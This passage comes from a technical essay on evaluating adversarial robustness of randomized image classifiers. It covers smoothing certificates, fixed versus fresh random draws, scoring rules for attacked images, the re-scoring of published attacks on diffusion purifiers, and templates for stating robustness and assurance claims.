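They fix this by rounding each noisy image to whole color levels before the network receives it. They also sample the rounded values directly, from probabilities calculated to high precision, so adding the noise introduces no rounding error. On the one-line example, this gives the correct radius of 0.6. The method still assumes a fair source of random bits, so it does not protect against a tampered generator.

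On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the corrected procedure certified 50.2% at radius 0.5 and 33.8% at radius 1.0, both with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified 18.2% at radius 1.5 and 11.2% at radius 2.0. Standard smoothing's figures were the same or differed by 0.2 points. Covering the whole ℓ∞ set at 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, so these 2019 networks are certified for that set on between 11% and 18% of images.

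To save time, Voráček and Hein generate one set of noise patterns and reuse it for every image. This takes about 10 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 32 seconds when new noise is generated for each one. Each certificate is still valid on its own, but the failures are no longer independent. The correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for a whole test set requires independence. For 500 images at 99% confidence, that correction allows for about four false certificates, while Markov's inequality, which doesn't require independence, guarantees only that there are fewer than 50. The images must also be chosen independently of the noise, because someone who knows the reused patterns could pick an image for which they produce a false certificate.

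Rounding is also a problem for certificates that involve no randomness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. The paper proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of possible rounding errors through the calculation.

### Replacing fresh draws with a fixed set

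An operator can also draw t values of the randomness once and return the majority label over those same values for every query. As with any fixed draw, an attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input, but may learn the values and tailor x' to them.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a large enough t removes this risk for most inputs. Let N be the number of altered versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, let η be a margin between 0 and 1/2, and let δ be a small failure chance. Their theorem sets

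t = (100/η²) · ln(N/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the one-time choice of draws, the error rate under attack is then at most δ plus the share of inputs whose hidden-draw error is 1/2 − η or more. This holds even if the attacker knows all t draws.

For one x' chosen in advance, a few draws are enough. If each draw errs with probability 10%, a majority of 11 draws is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But the attacker chooses x' after the draws are fixed, so the vote has to be right on every x'. At radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the number of possible x', N, can be as large as 17³⁰⁷², which has 3,780 digits. The proof bounds the chance of a wrong majority at one x' by exp(−2η²t) and multiplies this by N to cover every x'. Because this bound shrinks exponentially with t, the required number of draws t grows only with the logarithm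 of N.

With η = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

t = 625 × (3,072 × ln 17 + ln 100) ≈ 5.4 million.

This covers inputs with a hidden-draw error below 10%. The factor of 100 in the formula is much larger than necessary. The proof requires only N · exp(−2η²t) ≤ δ², which about 27,000 draws achieve. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 in 2019, 27,000 draws would take about 4 seconds per image, and 5.4 million would take about 14 minutes.

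Applying the theorem also requires knowing how many inputs have a low hidden-draw error, which a smoothing certificate can prove but an attack can't. In the example with radius 1.9, every x' within 4/255 per color value is at most 0.87 away from x, so the top label keeps a probability of at least 98%. By the same proof, about 15,000 fixed noise patterns would then have a 99.99% chance of giving the right majority on all of these x' at once. Unlike PREDICT's guarantee, this one would hold even if the attacker knew every pattern.

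Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defense that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones, and compared it with a vote over just 11 networks, each with its own permanent set of random filters. Accuracy under PGD was 63.02% for the vote over fixed networks and 62.49% for a vote over 30 fresh draws, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because they trained each network separately to suit its own filters, while the theorem covers fixed draws for one classifier without retraining. Both versions were also about three to four points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so it probably missed adversarial images here.

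Far fewer draws may be enough in practice. When Lucas and colleagues attacked smoothing with PGD, fixed and fresh noise did about equally well from five copies onward. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions near the same point, not from the noise being unpredictable. An energy-based purifier, which cleans the image before classification, gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh noise even with only one copy. But these results are for one attack. The 27,000 draws are enough to rule out every x' in the set, whereas a better search might still find an x' that defeats five known copies.

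### The averaged classifier as the object of the claim

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue that evaluators should judge a randomized defense by its average over all draws. Their own defense is an energy-based purifier that nudges an image toward a more natural appearance over 1,500 steps, adding fresh noise at each one. An ordinary classifier then scores the result. They define the defended classifier as

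F(x) = E over r [class scores for x purified with draw r],

and its label is the class with the highest average score. F is deterministic, and it is also exactly what an EOT attack tries to fool.

Hill and colleagues require an attacker to confirm each success with enough purified copies to approximate F closely, because a small sample can make an attack look successful when it isn't. With about 10 copies, many of their images changed label from run to run, but with about 150 the same images were consistently classified correctly. An attack that tests thousands of candidates on 10 copies each will eventually record a lucky draw as an adversarial example.

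This is sound if the deployed system also averages about 150 copies, in which case each prediction takes 225,000 purification steps. If the operator saves time by using one copy, the lucky draws are errors that an attacker can exploit, and the claim should be about the hidden-draw error of a single draw. The proof for PREDICT is about the ideal vote, and a separate bound connects it to the deployed vote by limiting how often the two return different labels.

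Averaging scores can also give a different answer from voting. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point on nine draws and trails by 10 on the tenth. It wins the vote nine to one but loses on average score. The smoothing certificate and the factor-of-two bound on the vote error are both based on label counts, so neither applies to F.

Hill and colleagues report 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but their attack used the crudest substitute gradient. On DiffPure, attacking with that gradient left accuracy about 35 points higher than attacking with a better one, so 54.90% may be far too high. Averaging over enough copies prevents an evaluator from counting lucky draws as successful attacks, but it can't make up for a weak attack.

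## Measuring the error probability at an attacked input

An attack on a randomized classifier produces an altered image x', which the classifier mislabels with some probability p. To estimate p, the evaluator submits x' many times, with a fresh random draw each time, and counts the wrong labels. Researchers turn that count into a score in at least five ways, and some of these methods include draws that the attack itself used.

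### Five scoring rules

The table shows the average error each rule records for images at three values of p. The rules that use several draws use 11, to avoid ties.

| An image counts as an error if | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 90% | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one draw is wrong | 10% | 40% | 90% | hidden-draw error |
| (share of 11 draws that are wrong) | 10% | 40% | 90% | hidden-draw error |
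| at least one of 11 is wrong | 69% | 99.6% | 100% | success within 11 submissions |
| all 11 are wrong | 0% | 0.004% | 31% | none that a deployed system has |
| most of the 11 are wrong | 0.03% | 25% | 99.97% | error of an 11-draw vote |

The first two rules have the same expected value, p, and the second is less noisy. The hidden-draw error H is the largest p in the perturbation set, so both rules estimate H from below. No rule in the table estimates the known-draw error, which allows a different x' for each draw.

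The all-wrong rule suits an attacker who wants to show that an attack is strong, as in the ten-out-of-ten tests of 2018. Ten errors in ten fresh draws show with 95% confidence that p is at least 74%. As a measure of robustness, the rule is far too lenient, since an image with p = 90% would pass an 11-draw test more than two thirds of the time. With more than two labels, the correct label can win a vote with fewer than half of the draws, so an evaluator using the majority rule should run the actual vote instead of counting errors.

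An evaluator who publishes the error count for each image lets readers apply whichever rule they need. If m of n draws were wrong, the chance of at least one error in k submissions is estimated by

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n, and k is at most n. Three errors in 100 draws give about 27% for ten submissions.

One draw per image is enough to estimate an average over a large test set. With 500 images, the draws add a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. But a single draw gives almost no information about any one image, so it can't support a threshold claim. Even 16 draws per image, the number Ye and colleagues used, are too few for a strict threshold, because an image with p = 5% has a 44% chance of producing no errors in 16 draws.

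### Why the score needs fresh draws

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 candidate perturbations for one image, and each fools the classifier on exactly 10% of draws. The evaluator scores every candidate on ten draws and keeps the one with the most errors. Any given candidate has a 0.16% chance of five or more errors, but the highest count among the 1,000 is at least five about 80% of the time, and it is usually exactly five. The evaluator would then report an error probability of 50%, although the selected candidate would produce about ten errors on 100 fresh draws.

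An attack that stops at the first wrong label, as the one by Kassis and colleagues did, is an extreme case of this bias.

The bias is different when the same draws are used to optimize the attack and then to score it. In the earlier example with three classifiers, each x' fools only one, so the hidden-draw error is 33%. An attacker who tailors x' to one sampled draw and scores it on that draw measures an error of 100%. The average score is 67% with two sampled draws and 63% with three. If the search is perfect, the average score equals the known-draw error when there is one draw and falls toward the hidden-draw error as the number of draws grows.

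Noisy scores can also lead the evaluator to discard the best candidate. Suppose one of the 1,000 has a true error probability of 40%. It gets five or more errors in ten draws only 37% of the time, so a weaker candidate will often score higher. The evaluator could instead keep every candidate with at least three errors, which would retain about 70 weak ones and, 83% of the time, the strong one. If the strong candidate is kept, another 100 draws for each will almost certainly identify it. The evaluator then needs a third set of draws for its final score, because the second set helped select it.

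Hill and colleagues used new draws but checked candidates during the attack. Whenever the average score over 15 purified copies gave a wrong label, they purified 150 new copies and counted the attack as successful if that average was wrong too. Each image had about 250 chances to fail, from 50 steps and five restarts. If an image's 150-copy average is wrong 1% of the time throughout the attack, and the averages are roughly normally distributed, the image fails the 15-copy check about 23% of the time and the full attack has a 44% chance of producing a false success. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some successes in their longer attacks were probably due to chance.

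### MEFA and the re-scoring of DiffAttack

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) measures the error probability after the attack has finished. One process attacks a purifier with exact gradients and saves the attacked images. A separate process then purifies each saved image as many times as the evaluator wants. This also saves a lot of computation. An attack experiment took four and a half days for an energy-based purifier and nine days for a diffusion purifier, whereas re-scoring took 27 seconds per image for the energy-based one.

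The framework can save the first image that gets a wrong label, the last image of the attack, and the image with the highest loss. Du and colleagues score the last or the highest-loss image. In an example they plot, the first misclassified image had a much lower loss than later ones, which makes it more likely that its wrong label was due to chance.

Du and colleagues used this process to re-score the attack from *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023). That attack adds a second loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from their noisy counterparts, to keep the gradient from fading over the many denoising steps. Kang and colleagues had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack, more than 20 points lower than under the best earlier attack. Du and colleagues ran the attack on 510 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255 and scored the saved results on fresh draws.

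| Purifier | Attack | First reported | Re-scored, one draw | Re-scored, 50 draws averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DiffPure | MEFA | – | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DDPM purifier | DiffAttack | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| DDPM purifier | MEFA | – | 40.20% | 35.29% |

DiffPure labels each image once, so 46.88% should be compared with 55.49%. The 61.57% is for a different system, which averages the class scores of 50 purified copies of each image. Part of the remaining gap of almost nine points may come from the choice of images, because the comparison doesn't include a score measured during the attack on the same 510 images.

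The original 46.88% was close to the 45.69% that the exact-gradient attack reached with separate scoring. Reusing draws makes a defense look weaker and a weak attack makes it look stronger, so the two errors seem to have roughly canceled in this case.

Averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack but lowered it under the stronger attack, probably because the stronger attack pushed more images past an error probability of one half. Against smaller perturbations, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, averaging raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% even under exact gradients.

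Du and colleagues also re-scored two other attacks on DiffPure. The adjoint attack, the type of attack behind DiffPure's original 70.64% figure, left 88.33% accuracy, compared with 93.33% on unaltered images. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 images, although the paper lists 100. The surrogate-gradient attack remained much more effective, leaving 50.39% accuracy, a few points above Lee and Kim's figure.

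Single draws are especially unreliable on small samples. In three trials on the same 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one draw per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws averaged.

### How AutoAttack and RobustBench handle randomness

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. Its versions for deterministic classifiers check for random outputs before they start. The version for randomized classifiers uses only one evaluation to decide whether an image fools the classifier.

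In March 2024 Buntender, in *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, proposed a correction to the program on GitHub. The single evaluation inflates the success rate, because one unlucky draw counts as a successful attack. That draw also removes the image from later attacks that might have found a better x'. Scoring the final images again fixes the first problem but not the second, so the defense looks too robust. The proposal was still open in March 2026, so the official program still had the uncorrected rule. A corrected copy is available separately as *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

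Liu and colleagues chose among candidates by evaluating each one 20 times, as they had for DiffPure. This lowered the accuracy of their DDPM purifier from 57.81% to 46.88% and of their DDIM purifier from 50.20% to 40.62%. PGD with EOT gave 48.63% and 44.73%. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they also used the same 20 evaluations to compute the final score. If they did, the 46.88% and 40.62% figures may be too low. For example, if three candidates each fool the classifier half the time, the best of them will appear to fool it on about 59% of 20 draws, on average.

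Noise can also interfere with AutoAttack's main component, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. When noise dominates, the loss rises on only about half of the steps, so the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, eight times in 100 steps, regardless of progress. After each halving, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far, but that loss may have been high by chance. With 20 draws per step, Du and colleagues found this attack and plain PGD about equally strong on the purifiers they tested, so the problem may be small when the attack averages enough draws.

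RobustBench avoids these questions by excluding randomized classifiers. As of May 2026, Croce and colleagues require "a fully deterministic forward pass (i.e. no randomness)" on the project page. They add that defenses that break the entry rules often only make gradient attacks harder, except for those with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier that samples noise at test time still doesn't qualify, because the exception applies only to this criticism. A defender could satisfy the rule by fixing the random draw, but the resulting figure would apply only to that draw and not to a system that makes fresh ones.

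### How many draws a claim needs

If an image has error probability p, the chance of n fresh draws without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. So 299 draws without an error support the claim "p is at most 1%" with 95% confidence. At this confidence level, the required number of error-free draws is roughly 3 divided by the claimed upper limit on p.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Errors observed | Draws needed |
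|---|---|---|
| p is at most 5% | 0 | 59 |
| p is at most 1% | 0 | 299 |
| p is at most 1% | 1 | 473 |
| p is at most 1% | 2 | 628 |
| p is at most 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| p is at most 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 |

The last row is the relevant one for a defender who wants to keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 100 submissions.

The evaluator must choose the number of draws in advance. Someone who repeats the 299-draw test up to ten times and reports only a run without errors will pass an image with p just above 1% about 40% of the time. Testing many images also raises the chance of a false pass. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 1% on all of 1,000 attacked images, the evaluator needs 986 draws without an error on each image.

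All of these numbers apply to one fixed x', chosen before the scoring draws. They don't measure the error probability at any other image in the perturbation set, so they put no upper limit on the hidden-draw error. A completely failed attack will produce long runs without an error, as will an unaltered photograph. But a high error count is evidence against the defense, however the attacker found x'.

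The gap can be large, as it was for the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues. Its accuracy was 54.90% under an attack that used 150 copies per image but a crude substitute gradient. Du and colleagues attacked a version of the same purifier with exact gradients, averaging over 50 copies, and found 6.08%. They had retrained it with a smoother activation function because the original's second derivative is zero, which weakens the exact-gradient attack. The retraining explains little of the difference, since the new version's accuracy under the old attack was still 49.80%.

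## Writing the claim and the argument that supports it

Athalye and colleagues advise defenders to make specific, testable claims. Their example is 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with "full white-box access". An evaluator who knows the dataset could start testing this claim on a deterministic classifier right away. With a randomized classifier, "full" access might or might not include the values drawn at random. Athalye and colleagues list these values and their distribution separately among the things a threat model may reveal to the attacker. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to state what they assume the attacker knows about the randomness.

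### A template for the claim

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Classifier as deployed | Weights, preprocessing, type and amount of randomness, number of draws per answer |
| Inputs covered | A listed test set, or a population and the way the evaluator sampled it |
| Perturbation set | Distance measure and radius, or another rule for allowed changes |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights, distribution of the draws, the draw itself |
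| Order | Whether the system makes the draw before or after the attacker chooses x' |
| Life of a draw | Fresh for each query or fixed; if fixed, which users, devices or sessions share it |
| Attempts | Number of submissions per input, and what each answer reveals |
| Failure | Which wrong labels count, and whether an abstention counts |
| Probability bound t | The highest failure probability the claim allows on one input |
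| Share of inputs s | The share of inputs on which the bound holds |
| Evidence | A proof, or a list of attacks with their settings |
| Confidence | The confidence level, and the random samples it refers to |

With these fields filled in, the claim has the form

Pr over (x, y) [E(x, y) ≤ t] ≥ s,

where E is the hidden-draw, known-draw or vote error, extended to k attempts if the attacker gets more than one.

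Whether the draw comes before the attack and whether the attacker knows its result need separate fields, because an early draw can still be secret. For example, a server might pick one network from an ensemble at startup, before any attacker arrives. If nobody outside knows the pick, the attacker's first submission succeeds with probability at most H, the hidden-draw error. The attacker can then use what the server's answers reveal to choose later submissions.

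Sharing a draw across devices doesn't change the average risk, but it makes the devices fail together. Suppose the known-draw error for some photograph is 20% and a manufacturer sells 10,000 devices with fixed draws. If each device has its own draw, a harmful version of the photograph exists for about 2,000 of them. If all the devices share one draw, there is an 80% chance that none is vulnerable and a 20% chance that all 10,000 are.

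The template has no field for the attacker's computing power, since making an attack slower doesn't make a classifier more robust. A limit on the number of attempts is different because the operator can enforce it.

The failure field depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware filter whose operator cares only about malicious programs that the filter labels harmless. The error probability should then cover only those mistakes. If abstentions don't count as failures, the claim also needs to include the abstention rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on unaltered inputs against the rejection threshold.

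The first field should give enough detail for someone else to run the same system. Athalye and colleagues ask for every setting, and preferably the source code and trained weights. Only four of the defenses they studied had complete code available. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them.

### Three complete claims

A certified claim can use the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for randomized smoothing:

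> The classifier labels 100 copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25), and returns the most common label or abstains. For at least 48% of 500 listed photographs, an attacker who alters the image by less than 0.5 in ℓ2 norm has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong label per submission. The attacker may know everything except the noise, which the system draws after each submission. Abstentions do not count as failures. The evidence is a proof combined with sampling, and the 48% holds with 99.9% confidence over the noise used for certification.

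In symbols, with 99.9% confidence,

H(x, y) ≤ 0.001 for at least 240 of the 500 photographs, where

H(x, y) = max over x' with ‖x' − x‖₂ < 0.5 of Pr over r [f(x', r) is a wrong label].

The claim sets no limit on attempts because the risk from each attempt adds to the total, which is at most 1% over ten attempts. The claim assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that rounding errors don't invalidate the proof.

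For an empirical claim about the hidden-draw error, suppose an operator samples 1,000 photographs at random from those a camera system receives. An evaluator runs a list of attacks on each one, selects the most damaging x' with one set of draws, and then labels it 1,000 times with new draws. On 930 photographs, all 1,000 labels are right. These invented results support the following claim:

> The classifier labels each photograph once, with a fresh draw, and never abstains. For at least 90% of the photographs this camera system receives, the listed attacks found no alteration of up to 8/255 per color value that gives an attacker more than a 10% chance of a wrong label in ten submissions. The attacker knows the weights and the distribution of the draws, but chooses the image before each draw. The sampling confidence is 95% and does not cover attacks outside the list.

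Let a(x) be the altered image that the listed attacks produced. In symbols,

Pr over (x, y) [1 − (1 − p(x))¹⁰ ≤ 0.10] ≥ 0.90, where p(x) = Pr over r [f(a(x), r) ≠ y].

The 95% covers two possible errors. A photograph with p above 1% could pass by luck, but the chance that this happens on any of the 1,000 photographs is at most 4.3%. The sample could also be unusually favorable. If the true share of photographs with p of at most 1% were below 90%, the chance of finding 930 or more such photographs in the sample would be less than 0.1%. At p = 1%, at least one of ten submissions succeeds 9.6% of the time, which is within the 10% limit.

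A known-draw claim must hold after the attacker has seen the randomness. The smoothing example with a fixed set of noise patterns meets this requirement, for a CIFAR-10 photograph on which all 100,000 noisy copies got the right label at σ = 0.5:

> The system draws 15,000 noise patterns once and returns the majority label over them for every query. With probability at least 99.99% over that draw, no alteration of up to 4/255 per color value can change the label of this photograph. The attacker may know the weights and all the patterns, and may submit any number of queries. A tie counts as a failure. The evidence is a proof that holds with 99.9% confidence over the noise used for certification.

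Writing R for the whole set of patterns, the claim is

K(x, y) = Pr over R [some x' within 4/255 of x gets a wrong majority] ≤ 0.0001.

If the single draw of patterns leaves the photograph vulnerable, it stays vulnerable until the operator draws new ones. The choice of photograph also must not depend on the patterns.

### "Cannot" and "did not"

The two certified claims rest on proofs of what no alteration can do, so they cover every x' in the perturbation set, including those that nobody has tried. The empirical claim is limited to what the listed attacks did not find among the images they reached, which are a tiny part of the set.

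The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks lists three possible results of a formal check: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A successful attack is a counterexample and justifies the word "can", but a failed attack is inconclusive, however long it ran. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs one way around a defense, and the defender, who has to show that no attack succeeds.

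A claim that an attack "did not" succeed can therefore be true even if the claim that attacks "cannot" succeed is false. For example, standard EOT did not push the tuned random-transform defense of Sitawarin and colleagues below about 71% accuracy, and that is still true even though a better attack later pushed it below that.

Even a proof supports the word "cannot" only for the inputs it covers. Carlini and colleagues point out that these are usually a specific set of examples, not the other inputs that a deployed system will receive. A claim should also avoid words such as "resists" and "withstands", because they hide whether the evidence is a proof or a test.

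### Rewriting "71% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT"

This phrase names an attack method and a score. The use of EOT suggests that the attacker knew the distribution of the draws but not the draws themselves. The phrase leaves much else open:

- which images the evaluator tested, how many, and how many the classifier got right without an attack
- the perturbation set
- the number of steps and of draws per step, whether the gradients were exact, and whether the attack had converged
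- whether the system answers with one draw or a vote, and whether it can abstain
- whether the scoring used fresh draws, and whether one wrong label was enough to count as an error
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- how the errors are spread over the images

The last two can matter more than the score. If each image were submitted ten times, the share of images classified correctly every time could range from about 3% to 71%, depending on how the errors are spread across the images.

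Suppose the evaluator's records contain the missing details. The phrase could then become:

> On 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step reduced accuracy from 90% to 71% within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The attacker knew the weights and the noise distribution, and chose each perturbed image before the noise was drawn. The classifier labels an image once, with fresh noise, and never abstains. The 71% is the average over 100 fresh noise draws per attacked image. On 550 images, at most five of the 100 labels were wrong, and on 200 images, more than half were wrong. Doubling the steps or the draws per step changed the average by less than one point.

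On these images, the result says that

averaged H ≥ 29%, up to the small sampling error of the scoring draws.

For CIFAR-10 images in general, the lower limit is about 26% with 95% confidence. A defender would like to claim that accuracy is *at least* 71%, but the inequality gives only an upper limit on accuracy. To argue that the true accuracy is close to 71%, the defender has to argue that the attack was close to the best possible one.

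### An assurance argument and its defeaters

The empirical claim about the camera system reports a test result. An assurance argument has to connect that result to what will happen when someone attacks, which is what an operator wants to know. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes generic templates for "argument defeaters", which reviewers can use to strengthen and check such an argument. A defeater here is a finding that would invalidate one of the argument's steps.

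- **Top claim:** for at least 90% of photographs, an attacker with ten submissions has at most a 10% chance of a wrong label.
  - **The draws are unpredictable and independent.**
    - Evidence: a review of the random number generator and its seeding, and statistical tests of the noise.
    - Defeater: someone predicts a draw before submitting, or two servers turn out to use the same seed.
  - **The attacker knows only what the claim allows.**
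    - Evidence: access controls, and a list of everything that an answer reveals.
    - Defeater: the attacker can see or choose the noise, for example because a phone app adds it before uploading the photograph.
  - **The search over altered images was strong enough.**
    - Evidence: attacks built for this defense, which succeed when the draw is fixed and don't improve with twice the steps or draws.
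    - Defeater: any other attack, even one prepared on a different network, finds an x' with an error probability above 1% on many of the photographs that passed.
  - **The evaluator measured the probabilities on fresh draws.**
    - Evidence: the saved images, and separate seeds for the attack, the selection and the scoring.
    - Defeater: a repeat of the scoring gives far more errors.
  - **The system limits attempts to ten per photograph.**
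    - Evidence: the server settings, and a test by someone trying to get around them.
    - Defeater: that person gets an answer to an eleventh version, perhaps from a second account or after changing one pixel.

If either of the first two steps fails, the attacker may know the draw, and the known-draw error becomes the relevant quantity. An operator should measure this error in advance to know how much protection would remain. The evaluator has to attack the classifier with a fixed draw anyway, to check that the attack works. Some leaks are not defeaters. For example, a log of yesterday's noise doesn't help an attacker if each new draw is independent of the old ones, but it could help a lot if the generator is predictable.

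The search is the hardest step to support. Carlini and colleagues suggest several easy checks on an attack. The attack should reach 100% success when the evaluator removes the limit on the perturbation, and it should break a deliberately weakened model. They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass all of it.

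In the camera example, the search step has little room for error. If a new attack pushed the error probability above 1% on just ten of the 930 photographs that passed, the remaining 920 would no longer support the 90% figure at 95% confidence. The absence of a published attack is weak evidence that none exists, because few papers look for one. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

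The scoring step is much easier to check, because the evaluator can label the saved images again. If an image's error probability is at most 1%, a new run of 1,000 draws should give about ten errors or fewer, and thirty would be almost impossible.

The limit on attempts depends more on the operator's software and staff than on the classifier. The system has to recognize when two slightly different files are versions of one photograph. A person with ten accounts might get 100 submissions instead of ten, and the highest chance of at least one success consistent with p ≤ 1% would rise from 9.6% to 63%.

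The argument assumes that the operator deploys the classifier that the evaluator tested. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack has to account for any change to a defense. Changing the noise level, the number of copies or the rule for abstaining would count as such a change.

### What standards and guidance say about randomized classifiers

NIST lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as the three classes of defense that have proven resilient against adversarial examples. It calls for testing new defenses with strong adaptive attacks, and notes that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test samples. But its chapter on adversarial examples mentions EOT only as a way to keep adversarial images effective under real-world changes, such as a new camera angle. NIST gives no advice in that chapter on how to word a claim about a randomized classifier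 or how to score one.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN/CENELEC adopted in Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). Part 1 classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical, and none of its headings concerns randomized models.

The introduction to Part 2, the standard on formal methods, describes a classifier as a mathematical function and robustness as a statement that is either true or false for a given network and image. This fits deterministic classifiers, including the ideal vote in randomized smoothing. An evaluator could make a randomized classifier fit by treating the draw r as a second input and checking whether any pair of x' and r gives a wrong label. Showing that no pair does would prove that the known-draw error is zero. With Gaussian noise, however, such a pair will almost always exist,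 because some extremely unlikely noise pattern can turn the photograph into a picture of something else. A useful formal statement about such a classifier therefore has to include a probability.

Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the natural place for advice on randomness. ISO/IEC (2025) published it as a draft, and voting closed on 28 April 2026, so the final text may differ. The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness recommends computing the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, with methods such as PGD or the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. The clause doesn't explain how to interpret the rate if the label changes between runs, and it doesn't mention EOT, the attacker's knowledge of the draw or repeated attempts. An evaluator could follow it and still repeat the weak single-step test of activation pruning.

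The draft discusses randomness inside a model as a way to measure uncertainty. In Monte Carlo dropout, the evaluator runs a network many times, randomly switching off different units each time. By the draft's criterion, the model is robust if its predictions vary little. That test is unsuitable for attacked images, because an x' that fools nearly every draw can produce steady but wrong predictions.

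Other parts of the ISO/IEC draft are useful for a randomized classifier. It would require evaluators to set and justify the pass threshold before the assessment, which prevents a defender from choosing t and s to suit the results. It also recommends a new assessment when deployment changes the numerical precision or the underlying software. Finally, it states that statistical methods are not sound, because they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist.

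Benchmarks don't have a standard procedure yet either. Croce and colleagues say they will lift their restrictions on the RobustBench leaderboard, including the one on randomized classifiers, if reliable standardized tests become available.

Published assurance frameworks for machine learning can supply the structure of the argument, but an evaluator has to check which probability they use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) organizes safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence, and one of its central quantities is the probability of misclassification per random input. That probability is a sensible measure of everyday reliability but not of robustness to attack, so an assurance case that covers both needs two separate claims, each with its own probability and evidence.
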